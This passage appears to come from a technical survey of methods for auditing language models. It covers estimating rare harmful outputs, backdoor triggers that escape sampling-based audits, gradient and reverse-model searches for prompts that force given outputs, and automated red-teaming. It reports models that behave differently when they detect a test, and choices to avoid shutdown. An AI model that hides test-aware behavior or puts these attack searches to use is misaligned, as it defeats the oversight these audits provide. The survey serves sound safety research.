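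Removing a model's remarks about testing doesn't necessarily remove its test behavior. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained model organisms to add type hints, a kind of annotation in Python code, more often in apparent tests than in apparent real use. They then resampled the models' reasoning until no detectable mention of testing was left. The gap between test and real use was still 7 percentage points in their main model and 65 points in a smaller one. They had trained both models to have such a gap, so the experiment can't show how common it is elsewhere. It does show that an auditor who deletes every transcript that mentions testing may still be measuring test behavior. A more direct check is to give the model the same task with and without signs of a test and compare what it does.

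## Estimating behavior too rare to show up in a test

If a behavior has probability p on each run, the chance that it occurs at least once in n independent runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 10⁻⁵, an auditor needs about 300,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it once, while a service that handles 10 million prompts a day would produce it about 100 times daily. Measuring the rate takes more runs. The relative error of a count is roughly one over the square root of the count, so getting it down to 10 percent takes about 100 occurrences, or 10 million runs. At p = 10⁻⁹, the same precision takes about 10¹¹ runs, as Yang, Mittal and colleagues calculate in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026).

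Auditors can estimate how often a rare behavior occurs with far fewer tests by extrapolating from milder cases, or by sampling from a model that misbehaves more often. Whether either approach works depends on why the behavior is rare.

### Rare outputs and rare inputs

The forward rate P(B) can be small because of output rarity or input rarity. Suppose it is one in a million. In a model with output rarity, every prompt might produce the behavior with probability one in a million. In a model with input rarity, one prompt in a million might produce it every time, while the rest never do. An auditor who samples 1,000 prompts 1,000 times each has a 63 percent chance of seeing the behavior in the first model and a 0.1 percent chance in the second. Sampling a million different prompts once each would give a 63 percent chance in both models.

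It seems common for a behavior to appear in only a small fraction of a model's answers to the same prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 openly harmful questions to five open models and sampled 10,000 answers per question from each model. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it answered 1.6 percent of the questions harmfully. With 10,000 random samples per question, 74 percent of the questions drew at least one harmful answer. The figures for Olmo-3-7B were 0.3 and 17.9 percent.

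False positives could account for some of these hits. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63 percent of the questions, even if every answer were harmless. Olmo's lower figure suggests that the judge errs less often than that, at least on Olmo's answers.

### Forecasting from the worst prompts

Jones and colleagues forecast rare behavior from the prompts that come closest to producing it. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. A test with 1,000 prompts gives rough values for Q(100) and Q(1,000), but Q(100,000) lies beyond it. To extrapolate, they convert each elicitation probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln P(B|x)), which rises as the probability rises. They then assume that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls in a straight line:

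ln(1/n) = aψ + b

They fit a and b by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. In terms of probabilities, the line is a power law, with k = −1/a:

−ln Q(n) = C n⁻ᵏ

Suppose that one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. As n rises from 100 to 1,000, −ln Q falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, and under the power law it keeps falling by a third each time n grows tenfold. The forecast elicitation probability is then 0.2 percent for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 1.7 percent for the worst in 100,000, although an auditor who sampled each of the 1,000 test prompts once would probably not have seen the behavior.

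The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three distributions, and the line holds for one of them, the Gumbel. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel by analogy with how regularly a model's training loss falls with more computation, so the main evidence for the method is how well it forecasts.

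In their main test, Jones and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained without refusals to write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They then computed the probability that a model would answer each prompt with one particular harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model and no sampling. They used 100 to 1,000 of the prompts to forecast the results for 10,000 or more. In a second test, 100,000 system prompts set up an assistant for various trades and tones, and the model chose between two actions, one of which sought power, avoided shutdown or copied the model elsewhere. Their method fits a line to the ten highest scores, while the baseline fits a bell curve to all the scores.

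| Quantity forecast | Tail fit: mean error in powers of ten | Baseline: mean error in powers of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of the harmful sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts on which a telltale keyword passes a set probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful sentence, sampling each prompt once | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest probability of the misaligned action | 0.06 | 0.12 |

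An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50. Much of this error involves very small probabilities, because a model seldom produces one exact sentence. The forecasts improved as the test set grew. When extrapolating from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86 percent of the misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten. The tail fit's forecasts for the harmful sentence were too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for the baseline. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they can lead a developer to believe a model is safer than it is.

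In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts and counted those that contained a keyword from the real instructions, such as "bleach" for chlorine gas. The mean error was a factor of 1.5. When no test prompt reached an elicitation probability of 0.5 but a later one did, the method forecast this 75 percent of the time. This test came closer to what an auditor wants to know because it counted answers with the keyword in any wording, though a keyword doesn't make an answer useful to an attacker.

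None of these forecasts went beyond three orders of magnitude, because checking a longer one would have taken millions or billions of prompts. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue beyond that range. But the line is fitted to only ten data points, and in one application they found that the method tends to overestimate, increasingly so for longer forecasts. They also always drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same distribution.

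### How importance sampling works

A forecast of this kind needs P(B|x) for every test prompt, and counting rare outputs is an expensive way to get it. Importance sampling is cheaper. The auditor draws outputs from a second model, the proposal q, which shows the behavior often, and then corrects for the difference between q and the target model p:

P(B|x) = Σ p(y|x) B(y) = Σ q(y|x) · [p(y|x) / q(y|x)] · B(y)

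The sums run over all outputs y. The right-hand side is an average over outputs drawn from q, so the auditor can estimate it by sampling N outputs from q. Each sampled output that shows the behavior gets the weight p(y|x)/q(y|x), which is 1/1,000 if the output is 1,000 times more likely under q than under p. The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by N. It is unbiased, meaning its expected value is P(B|x), provided that q can produce any output that shows the behavior if p can.

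The ideal proposal is the target model's own distribution restricted to outputs that show the behavior:

q*(y) = p(y|x) B(y) / P(B|x)

Every sample from q* shows the behavior and has the same weight, P(B|x), so one sample gives the exact answer. However, writing down q* requires P(B|x), which is the number the auditor is trying to estimate. q* is also the posterior over outputs that no method in PosteriorBench could sample both faithfully and with little compute.

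Real proposals fall short of q*, and the worst failures come from outputs that q samples too rarely. Suppose the target model shows a behavior in two wordings, the first with probability 10⁻⁶ and the second with probability 9 × 10⁻⁶, so the true total is 10⁻⁵. A proposal produces the first wording half the time and the second once in a million samples. In 1,000 samples the auditor sees about 500 hits, nearly always all in the first wording, and estimates 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the true value. In about one of every 1,000 repetitions, the second wording appears with a weight of 9 and the estimate jumps to about 0.01, about 1,000 times the true value. These rare overestimates make the average over all repetitions correct, even though almost every individual estimate is too low.

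Yang and colleagues split the variance of the estimate into two parts. If r is the share of q's outputs that show the behavior, then

variance = (P(B|x)² / N) · [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r]

where χ² measures how far q's mix of such outputs departs from the target model's mix. Ordinary sampling has χ² = 0 but a tiny r, and for the example above the bracket comes to about 100,000. With the bad proposal it comes to about 810,000. That proposal shows the behavior in half its outputs and still has eight times the variance of ordinary sampling.

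Long outputs make good coverage harder, because an output's weight is a product with one factor per token. If p exceeds q by 5 percent at each of 200 tokens, the weight is about 17,000. Poor coverage may also go unnoticed because, as Yang and colleagues point out, steady weights among the sampled outputs don't guarantee that q covers the ones that never appeared.

### Building a proposal that misbehaves

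Angell and colleagues build their proposal by steering the target model along the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless examples, which makes harmful answers more likely. To keep q close to p, they can blend the steered model's token probabilities with the original's, or switch back to the original model after the first few tokens. They choose the settings using a tenth of the questions.

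On the 313 harmful questions, estimates from 1,000 samples from the proposal generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting, and could estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples. It also worked for flattery and made-up facts, tested on two models with 20 leading questions per behavior. The savings were larger for flattery, which was rarer. The reference counts came from 10,000 samples per question, so they can't confirm the much smaller probabilities the method also reports.

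The steering approach needs examples of the behavior before it can start. Yang and colleagues avoid this by training a copy of the model to produce the event, a method they call iterative unalignment. A differentiable signal related to the event guides the training before the event has ever occurred. For example, if the event is that a particular token appears somewhere in the output, training raises that token's probability at every position. Training tends to settle on a few easy ways of producing the event, so the method penalizes departures from the original model and adjusts the strength of the penalty according to how uneven the weights become.

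They tested the method on 319 events in GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2, with probabilities down to 10⁻⁹. Most events were the appearance of a chosen token. The model assigns that token a probability at every step, so ordinary runs give a precise reference value even when the token never appears. For 50-token outputs and events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, estimating the probability to within a factor of ten in 95 percent of repetitions took about 1,100 samples from the proposal, compared with 92 million from the original model. Even including the computation used to train the proposal, the method needed about 950 times less computation.

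Training takes more computation than it saves when the event is relatively common. For one three-word sequence with a probability of 0.26 percent, the method used about 60 times as much computation as ordinary sampling. The method also saved less computation on more complicated events. When three words had to appear in any order, the largest saving was 11-fold, for an event with a probability of about 4 in a million. These tests used small models, short outputs and events with a ready-made training signal. For an agent that deletes important data, Yang and colleagues suggest training toward a necessary step, such as issuing a delete command, but an auditor would have no precise reference to check the result against.

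### Estimating without a proposal model

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original model and changes only which partial outputs the model continues. The method comes from physical simulation. Many outputs start in parallel, each with an equal share of the total weight. At set checkpoints, the algorithm groups similar partial outputs, copies those in sparse groups and drops some from crowded ones, while keeping each group's total weight the same. The estimate is the total weight of the finished outputs that show the behavior. It is unbiased for any grouping, but efficient only if the grouping is good.

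The first test estimated how often a small story-writing model produces a toxic story from a given opening. Direct sampling gave a reference rate of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. Grouping by the model's activations early on and by a toxicity score later made the method about twice as efficient as direct sampling. Grouping by the toxicity score alone made it less than half as efficient as direct sampling, and random grouping was even less efficient. The averages over 40 repetitions came close to the reference rate, but a typical single estimate was off by more than the rate itself. The reference rate is also uncertain, since it rests on only about 13 toxic stories in a million samples, which gives a relative error near 28 percent. The comparison therefore can't confirm the method's reported errors of 1 to 4 percent.

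A clearer advantage is that the samples remain useful when the definition of the behavior changes. For another opening, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which raised the reference rate from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. One of their best groupings gave an estimate within about 1 percent of the reference. Reusing samples from a steered proposal gave an estimate 58 percent too low, because that proposal had concentrated on outputs that met the old definition. An auditor whose judge or policy may change has good reason to prefer samples from the original model.

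*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), by Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, uses another method from physics. The method cuts an existing output at some point, has the model rewrite the rest, and accepts or rejects the new version so that the chain of outputs drifts toward unusual scores. It then combines several chains, each with a different strength of bias, using importance weights. As an example, the paper estimates the chance that a tiny model trained on children's stories writes something very hard to read. When Yang and colleagues ran this method on their single-token events, it estimated the probabilities of moderately rare ones accurately but found no cases of events with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵, even with 1.38 times the computation of their own method.

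### When the unusual part is the prompt

Most of these estimators measure how rare an output is for a single prompt, so their estimates depend on the exact wording. Angell and colleagues had a language model paraphrase 309 of their harmful questions in 25 ways each. They estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would answer one question, about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, harmfully with a probability of 1.3 × 10⁻⁷, but the estimate for one of its paraphrases was 0.28. A very small P(B|x) for one wording is therefore weak evidence of how the model will respond when other users phrase the same request differently.

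Estimates for many prompts can be used to make forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues. Angell and colleagues used 30 percent of the paraphrases to predict how high the risk would climb on the rest, and the predictions were close. But they split the paraphrases at random, so both groups contained paraphrases of the same questions, and the predictions were tested on new wordings more than on new requests.

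Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, measure input rarity directly, using only prompts and responses. Their tool, RareTrap, uses a small helper model's representation of its vocabulary to turn a list of random numbers into a string of 40 tokens. This defines an explicit distribution over prompts. To reach the rare end of this distribution, RareTrap runs 1,000 prompts, keeps the 100 with the most extreme responses, and generates variations on them whose responses are at least as extreme. It then repeats the step with a higher threshold. Each completed step multiplies the estimate by 0.1.

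For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the behavior was a response of 20,000 tokens or more. The threshold rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then 8,118, and 33.5 percent of the last group reached 20,000. This gives an estimated probability of 0.1³ × 0.335, or about 3.4 × 10⁻⁴. The estimate took 3,700 runs, and direct sampling with the same number would have found about one case. For GPT-5.4 the estimate was 1.3 percent, and nearly all of those responses used the whole token allowance on hidden reasoning and returned no visible text.

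These figures don't describe ordinary use, since users don't write prompts by picking tokens this way. Swapping the helper model changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude, because it changed the distribution D. Eshra and colleagues can still compare models by using the same helper for each. They checked four configurations against direct sampling, and in each the average estimate fell within the 95 percent interval. They make no claim about accuracy at much smaller probabilities.

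Importance sampling can also be done over inputs. Yang and colleagues describe earlier work by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, who estimated how often a chosen token would be a model's most likely next token on random inputs. Wu and Hilton built their proposal distributions by searching for inputs that made the chosen token more likely.

### Why a missing trigger leaves no tail

Suppose a backdoored model has a trigger that occurs in one prompt in 10 million and always works. On a service with 10 million prompts a day, the behavior appears about once a day. A test of 100,000 prompts from the same traffic has a 1 percent chance of including the trigger. If it doesn't, every elicitation probability in the test comes from an ordinary prompt. A clean model that treats ordinary prompts the same way would produce the same ten highest probabilities, and therefore the same line and forecast. That forecast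 is badly wrong for the backdoored model, even if it is accurate for the clean one.

Extreme value theory doesn't prevent this, because it describes what happens once n is large enough. Here n has to reach about 10 million before the trigger enters the tail, and at that point Q(n) jumps to 1. The curve at smaller n shows no sign of the jump. Jones and colleagues warn more generally that a test set may be too small to capture the extreme tail. If the trigger is a password that only an attacker knows, it may not occur in past traffic, and then a larger sample of that traffic won't help either.

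Importance sampling over outputs doesn't find the trigger for a hidden behavior. If input x lacks the trigger, the true P(B|x) may be practically zero, and a good estimate will be too. A steered proposal might still produce the behavior, which would be a useful clue, but the importance weights would make its contribution to the estimate tiny. A proposal over inputs can include the trigger, but it will sample an exact string often only if it favors that string, and finding the string is the inverse query.

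RareTrap's rising bar has the same weakness, since it relies on prompts that get partway to the behavior. If a backdoor needs an exact string, a prompt with all but one of its tokens may get the same ordinary response as any other, so the method can't identify it as close to the trigger. A trigger that has partial effects is easier to detect. If a model writes insecure code when it believes the year is 2028, a prompt that hints at the date may raise P(B|x) a little, and enough such prompts in the test would raise the highest scores. For an exact string with no partial effect, the auditor has to search for the input itself.

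## Searching for a prompt that yields a given output

The narrowest inverse query fixes one exact output, such as a particular insult or a person's name, and looks for a prompt that makes the model produce it. This is an optimization problem. Among all allowed prompts x, the auditor wants the one that maximizes the log-probability of the target output y:

log p(y|x) = Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

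The sum has one term for each token of the target, and a single pass through the model computes all the terms. The auditor can restrict the search, for instance to prompts that share no tokens with the target, which excludes prompts that ask the model to repeat the target.

The elicitation problem, as *Elicitation without Backpropagation* defines it, is more general. The auditor chooses a function U that scores each continuation Y, and looks for the allowed prompt z with the highest average score:

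J(z) = E[U(Y)], where the model generates Y from z

If U is 1 for the target output and 0 for everything else, J(z) is the probability of the target. If U is the judge's function B, J(z) is the elicitation probability.

Engineers usually optimize neural networks with gradients, which measure how a score responds to a tiny change in each input number. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, so an auditor with white-box access can compute a gradient for the prompt. But a prompt can't change by a tiny amount. A small step away from the embedding of "cat" lands on a point that belongs to no token, and the nearest token may affect the output quite differently. Search methods therefore either use the gradient only to guess which token swaps look promising, or search among the points between token embeddings and convert the result back to tokens.

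### Swapping one token at a time

Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, introduced an algorithm called ARCA that searches over prompts and outputs together. An auditor can ask for a French prompt that the model continues in English, for example, without choosing either text. A function φ(x, o) scores how well a prompt x and an output o fit the request. The output must also be the one the model gives when it always picks the most likely next token. That condition is either met or not, so it has no useful gradient, and ARCA instead maximizes

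φ(x, o) + λ log p(o|x)

where λ sets the weight of the second term. Starting from random tokens, ARCA repeats four steps:

1. Choose one position in the prompt or the output and hold all other tokens fixed.
2. Use gradients to estimate the objective for every token in the vocabulary at that position.
3. Compute the exact objective for the few tokens with the highest estimates, and keep the best.
4. Move to the next position, and stop when the model gives the output and φ is high enough, or when the budget runs out.

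In an example with invented numbers, "boat" replaces "house" in the prompt "The old house". The target output is "sank", to which the model gives a probability of 0.1 percent before the swap. Each word is one token, and each embedding has two numbers. The embedding of "house" is (1, 0), and the gradient of the target's log-probability there is (−1, 2). The estimated change in log-probability from a swap is the dot product of the change in embedding and the gradient. The embedding of "boat" is (0, 1.5), so the estimate is (−1)(−1) + (1.5)(2) = 4.

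| Replacement for "house" | Embedding | Estimated change in log-probability | Exact probability of "sank" |
|---|---|---|---|
| boat | (0, 1.5) | +4.0 | 1% |
| ship | (0.5, 1.5) | +3.5 | 5% |
| bridge | (0.5, 0.5) | +1.5 | not computed |
| Titanic | (2, 0.5) | 0 | not computed |

If the algorithm checks the top two exactly, it chooses "ship", although the estimate favored "boat". But it still misses any good token that the estimate ranked below the top two. "The old Titanic" might have given 30 percent, for example, but the algorithm never tries it. ARCA reduces such errors by averaging the gradients at several random tokens, whereas older methods use only the gradient at the current token.

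Jones and colleagues tested ARCA on GPT-2, using online comments that at least half of the human annotators had marked as toxic. On the three-token comments for which at least one run of any method found a prompt, ARCA succeeded in 58 percent of its runs and an earlier method, AutoPrompt, in 29 percent. In another task, the methods searched for any harmless prompt with a toxic continuation, and could change the output as well as the prompt. ARCA succeeded reliably, while AutoPrompt never did. When choosing an output token, ARCA takes account of how well it fits the text before and after it, whereas AutoPrompt can use only the text after it.

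The search also exploited errors in the judge. When φ relied on a neural toxicity classifier, ARCA returned non-toxic text that the classifier scored as toxic, so the team switched to a cruder score that adds up the toxicity of individual tokens. Any auditor who optimizes against an automated judge faces this problem, because the search favors whatever scores highest, including text the judge has scored wrongly.

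### Language models that read backwards

An ordinary language model predicts each token from those before it. The probability of a text can equally be built up from the end:

p(x₁, …, x_T) = Π p(xₜ | xₜ₊₁, …, x_T)

*Ledom* (2025) describes a model trained on ordinary text with the token order reversed. Given the end of a text, such a model can generate what might have come before it.

*Eliciting Language Model Behaviors Using Reverse Language Models* (Pfau, Infanger and colleagues, 2023) used a reverse model to look for prompts that lead to toxic statements. Given a statement, the reverse model guided a beam search, which extends several promising prefixes at once, toward prefixes that made the statement likely under the ordinary model. The reverse model had only 160 million parameters. For an ordinary model of the same size, it found better prompts than greedy coordinate gradient (GCG),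 the token-swapping method that produced the junk string for "Sebastian Vettel". Its prompts were also more likely than GCG's to work on Llama 2.

A reverse model generates text that plausibly precedes the target, so its prompts tend to be readable. But it learns what is plausible from its training text, which may not reflect the quirks of the model under audit. If someone has planted a nonsense trigger in that model, a reverse model trained on ordinary text is unlikely to generate it.

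*PTP* (Suhail, Naidu et al., 2026) instead trains the reverse model on text from the audited model. The audited model writes up to 256 tokens starting from each token in its vocabulary, and the reverse model learns from these texts in reverse order. It is then fine-tuned on a few hundred real prompts and the audited model's responses. The method needs only black-box access. On 100 test prompts for a small Qwen chat model, it scored 64.8 percent on a measure of exact recovery, compared with 25.4 percent for a rival method that also uses only text. The share of 100 prompts recovered in full would be a whole number, so this measure probably gives credit for individual tokens. The score fell to 17 percent when the responses came from a Llama model with a different vocabulary, although the recovered prompts stayed close in meaning to the originals.

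Li and colleagues also begin with a reverse model, which they then train further to make an investigator agent.

### Recovering the exact input

After an incident, an auditor may have a harmful output and want the input that led to it. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm for this called SODA. It replaces each unknown token with a mixture of all the tokens in the vocabulary and feeds the model the weighted average of their embeddings. Because the weights can change smoothly, SODA can adjust them by gradient descent. After every step, it takes the token with the largest weight at each position and checks whether the resulting prompt reproduces the output.

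The search easily gets stuck, and much of SODA's design is meant to prevent that. It keeps pulling the weights back toward an even mixture, clears the optimizer's memory every 50 steps and restarts from random weights every 1,500. Recovery in the main test fell from 79.5 percent to 20.0 percent without the pull toward an even mixture, and to 44.2 percent without the resets.

In the main tests, SODA sees more than the output text. It gets the logits for the next token, which are the model's raw scores for every token in the vocabulary. The table shows how often it recovered inputs made of random tokens exactly:

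| Model | 1 token | 2 tokens | 3 tokens | 4 tokens | 5 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, 33 million parameters | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.4% | 98.5% |
| GPT-2 Small, 85 million | 99.9% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 97.3% | 93.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion | 100% | 100% | 99.7% | 98.9% | 92.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 99.9% | 96.2% | 93.2% | 87.2% | 67.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 100% | 99.6% | 93.8% | 74.1% | 42.4% |

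The Qwen models' vocabulary is about three times as large as the others', and Skapars and colleagues think vocabulary size matters more than the number of parameters. Length also matters a great deal. SODA recovered none of the texts of 15 to 25 tokens containing personal details exactly, even with the small TinyStories model.

Recovery also depends on how much of the output is available. SODA recovered 99.9 percent of TinyStories inputs of up to three tokens from the full logits for one output token. From the text alone, it recovered 0.7 percent with one output token and 16.7 percent with 100. An auditor investigating a real incident usually has only the text, and the prompt is usually much longer than three tokens.

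The information is lost when the model turns its internal state into text. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, under standard conditions, the probability over the random starting weights that two different prompts give a model the same internal state at the last token is zero. They also show how to recover the prompt from the internal states at every position. The state at position t depends only on the tokens up to t, so their algorithm, SipIt, can identify the tokens one at a time, in order. For a prompt of 20 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary, SipIt checks at most about a million candidates, whereas there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts. It recovered every token of 100 such prompts, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average.

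SipIt tries real tokens throughout its search. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) instead searches the points between tokens and chooses a token only at the end. This recovered 66.9 percent of ten-token GPT-2 prompts exactly, and 97.5 percent with twice as many steps and 10,000 nearby tokens checked instead of 2,000. When it got a token wrong, the search had settled near another token, and extra steps didn't bring it closer to the right one. These errors were easy to detect because a wrong token leaves a visible mismatch with the recorded state, which the correct token reproduces almost perfectly.

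These results help an auditor who has internal states from a past run but not the prompt. They don't help with a behavior that nobody has yet observed, because there are no recorded states to match.

### A search without backpropagation

Computing a gradient requires backpropagation, a backward pass through the whole model at every step. The method in *Elicitation without Backpropagation* avoids this for toy models trained on sequences from simple random sources, such as coins with different biases. To predict the next token well, such a model has to behave as if it were inferring the source from the tokens so far. After six 1s, for example, it predicts more 1s, because the coin is probably biased.

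The method looks for sources whose sequences would score highly under U, then for a prompt that makes those sources probable. It first runs the model 5,000 times without a prompt to estimate how probable each source is at the start. It can reuse those samples for any U, and the search itself never runs the model.

The results against GCG were mixed. In a test of finding prompts that lead to balanced brackets, the better version of the method found the best possible six-token prompt in every run. With 50-token prompts, GCG found prompts that gave balanced brackets 61 percent of the time, compared with about 2 percent for the new method. All the tests used a vocabulary of two symbols and continuations of four tokens. The theory fits real language models loosely at best, so the method isn't yet a tool for auditing them.

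### What a found prompt shows

A prompt that reproduces an output may not be the one that caused it. In an example from Skapars and colleagues, the TinyStories model responds "You should be ashamed of yourself" both to a question about whether Brad Pitt died in 2022 and to a string of nonsense ending in "decre grossziewic". When SODA had one output token to match, 98.2 percent of the inputs it found were not the original. That share fell to 48.8 percent with 10 output tokens and to zero with 50. These inputs had at most three tokens. Longer prompts allow far more coincidental matches, so an auditor would need more output to be equally sure of having found the original.

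Unconstrained searches typically return nonsense strings like this one. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) reports that unintelligible prompts can reproduce a model's response to a normal prompt more closely than a readable reconstruction by GPT-4 does. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025) reports that such prompts consist mainly of punctuation and nouns that are rare in the training data, and that a small subset of the model's activations is enough to tell them from natural text. A behavior that appears only with these prompts may therefore be weak evidence of how the model treats ordinary users.

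Adding a fluency term, log p(x), to the objective favors readable prompts, but whether it helps depends on the true input. In SODA's tests, the term raised exact recovery from 95.7 to 98.1 percent for children's stories like those in the model's training data, but lowered it from 79.5 to 75.3 percent for random tokens. Readable prompts can also be less reliable at producing the target output. In Nando Tezoh and colleagues' trivia experiment, the sampler's readable questions made the answer slightly less likely than the real questions did, while GCG's gibberish strings often made it much more likely.

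Success can also reflect the power of the search more than any tendency of the model. ARCA found prompts for the names of US senators in 72 percent of its runs on GPT-2. One was "Russia USPS chairman", which the model completed with "Ed Markey". The search could find a prompt for most names on the list, so this result doesn't show that GPT-2 associates the senator with Russia. An auditor who finds a prompt that yields "X is a murderer" should run the same search for "X is a plumber". If both are equally easy to produce, the first result is not evidence of a particular bias against X.

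Still, strange prompts are good evidence about deliberate misuse, because an attacker can search on an open model and then try the result on a closed one. Jones and colleagues took 100 prompts that led GPT-2 to produce toxic comments and gave them to the much larger GPT-3, where 20 percent also produced toxic text. A nonsense string that produces a certain output is also enough to refute a developer's claim that no input can make its model produce it.

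An auditor can use forward queries to test whether such a string points to a wider problem, by rewriting it in plain language and measuring how often each version produces the behavior. If the behavior disappears when the wording is natural, the finding matters mainly because attackers could use the string.

### When the search finds nothing

A search that changes one token at a time can stop at a local optimum, a prompt that no single change improves even though a much better one exists. Suppose a target output has a probability of 2 percent after "New York" and 40 percent after "Los Angeles", but only 0.1 percent after "Los York" or "New Angeles". To get from "New York" to "Los Angeles", the search would have to pass through a worse prompt, so it stays at "New York".

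A search can miss the best prompt even when there are few to choose from. The toy models in *Elicitation without Backpropagation* have only 64 possible six-token prompts, few enough to rank them all. When GCG searched one of these models for a prompt that would make continuations follow a target pattern, its final prompt ranked between 5th and 16th on average, depending on the pattern. ARCA's 58 percent success rate means that 42 percent of its runs failed even though some method had found a prompt for the same comment.

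Skapars and colleagues suggest using SODA to check an accusation against a developer in which someone publishes an offensive text, says that a certain model wrote it, and keeps the prompt secret. If SODA finds no prompt that produces the text, an auditor can use its past success rate to estimate how likely it is that none exists. Their figures suggest that a failed search would rarely settle whether such a prompt exists. When searching for inputs of up to three tokens that would reproduce 25 tokens of text from TinyStories, SODA found one within 1,000 steps about 17 percent of the time. An auditor who thought there was a 50 percent chance that such an input existed should therefore lower that estimate to only about 45 percent after a failed search. More steps would make a failure more informative, but real prompts are far longer than three tokens.

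### One string in place of a behavior

Most audits are about behaviors rather than exact strings. If a string y shows behavior B, then P(B|x) is at least p(y|x), because y is one of the outputs that show B. A prompt that makes the string likely therefore makes the behavior likely. But a prompt can make the behavior likely without making that string likely. A model may never produce one particular wording of the instructions for making a poison but readily give the same instructions in other words, and a search for the exact string would miss this.

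An output can also match the target string without showing the behavior. One of ARCA's hits on the list of toxic comments was "gotta cut the", which GPT-2 completed with "crap". The word is mildly rude, but the sentence insults nobody. Searches designed for attacks often target the opening words of a cooperative answer, but a model can write those words and then refuse or give useless information. In both cases, someone has to judge the full response before the result counts as an example of the behavior.

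The problems ARCA leaves open, according to Jones and colleagues, include failures that no single prompt-output pair or objective can capture. Flattery is an example, since it can take countless forms and depends on what the user said before. To search for it, an auditor needs a U that accepts any flattering response, which usually means using a language model as the judge. The judge takes finished text as input and returns a verdict, so gradients cannot be passed from the verdict back to the prompt.

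## Training agents to bring out a described behavior

A judge's verdict can serve as a reward even though it provides no gradient with respect to the prompt. An investigator agent writes a prompt in ordinary language, the target model responds, and the judge scores the response against a written description of the behavior. The auditor then trains or instructs the investigator to write more prompts like those that scored well. This is automated red-teaming, an inverse query in which B is a description, such as "the model apologizes for a mistake it did not make", and the answer is a prompt that a person might have typed. As Skapars and Manino (2026) recount in *BLOOM-WILT*, Perez and colleagues introduced the basic arrangement in 2022, with one model writing test inputs for another and a classifier scoring the results.

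*Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the methods by how they use the target model. Some rely on prior knowledge alone, as when a researcher asks a language model to write test questions. Offline methods learn from the target's responses to an existing set of prompts. Online methods learn from its responses to the investigator's own prompts, so they can adapt to the particular model. One test checked whether a model gives up a correct answer when the user disputes it. Fixed test cases published in February 2024 hardly ever produced this failure in models released a year later. After a few thousand queries to the target, online methods produced it in 45 percent of attempts on average. A near-perfect score on an old public test is therefore weak evidence that a newer model doesn't have the fault.

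### Learning to write prompts for a given text

Li and colleagues begin offline, with a reverse model trained on swapped pairs of prompts and responses. In their main test of the method, the pairs came from a million passages of web text. The reverse model writes prompts on the right topic, but they don't reliably make the target text likely. The next stage, direct preference optimization, trains the investigator on comparisons:

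1. The investigator writes several prompts for a target text y.
2. The target model's probabilities show how likely each prompt makes y.
3. The algorithm pairs the prompts up and marks the better one in each pair as the winner, x⁺, and the other as the loser, x⁻.
4. Training adjusts the investigator π to maximize

log σ( β log [π(x⁺|y) / π₀(x⁺|y)] − β log [π(x⁻|y) / π₀(x⁻|y)] )

Here π₀ is the investigator before the update, σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how close π stays to π₀. The expression grows when the investigator makes winners more likely than before and losers less likely.

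This training tends to settle on one trick, such as the "repeat after me" prompts. Li and colleagues counter it with a method based on Frank-Wolfe optimization, an algorithm from 1956. They train the investigator again in several rounds, and from the second round on the reward is

log p(y|x) − λ log π_prev(x|y)

where π_prev is a weighted average of the investigators from earlier rounds. The second term penalizes prompts that those investigators would readily have written. Suppose that a "repeat after me" prompt yields the text 90 percent of the time and that earlier investigators write it with probability 0.1. A new kind of prompt yields the text 30 percent of the time, and they write it with probability 10⁻¹². With λ at 0.5, the value in the web-text experiment, the old prompt earns a reward of about 1.0 and the new one about 12.6. The new prompt wins although it works a third as often.

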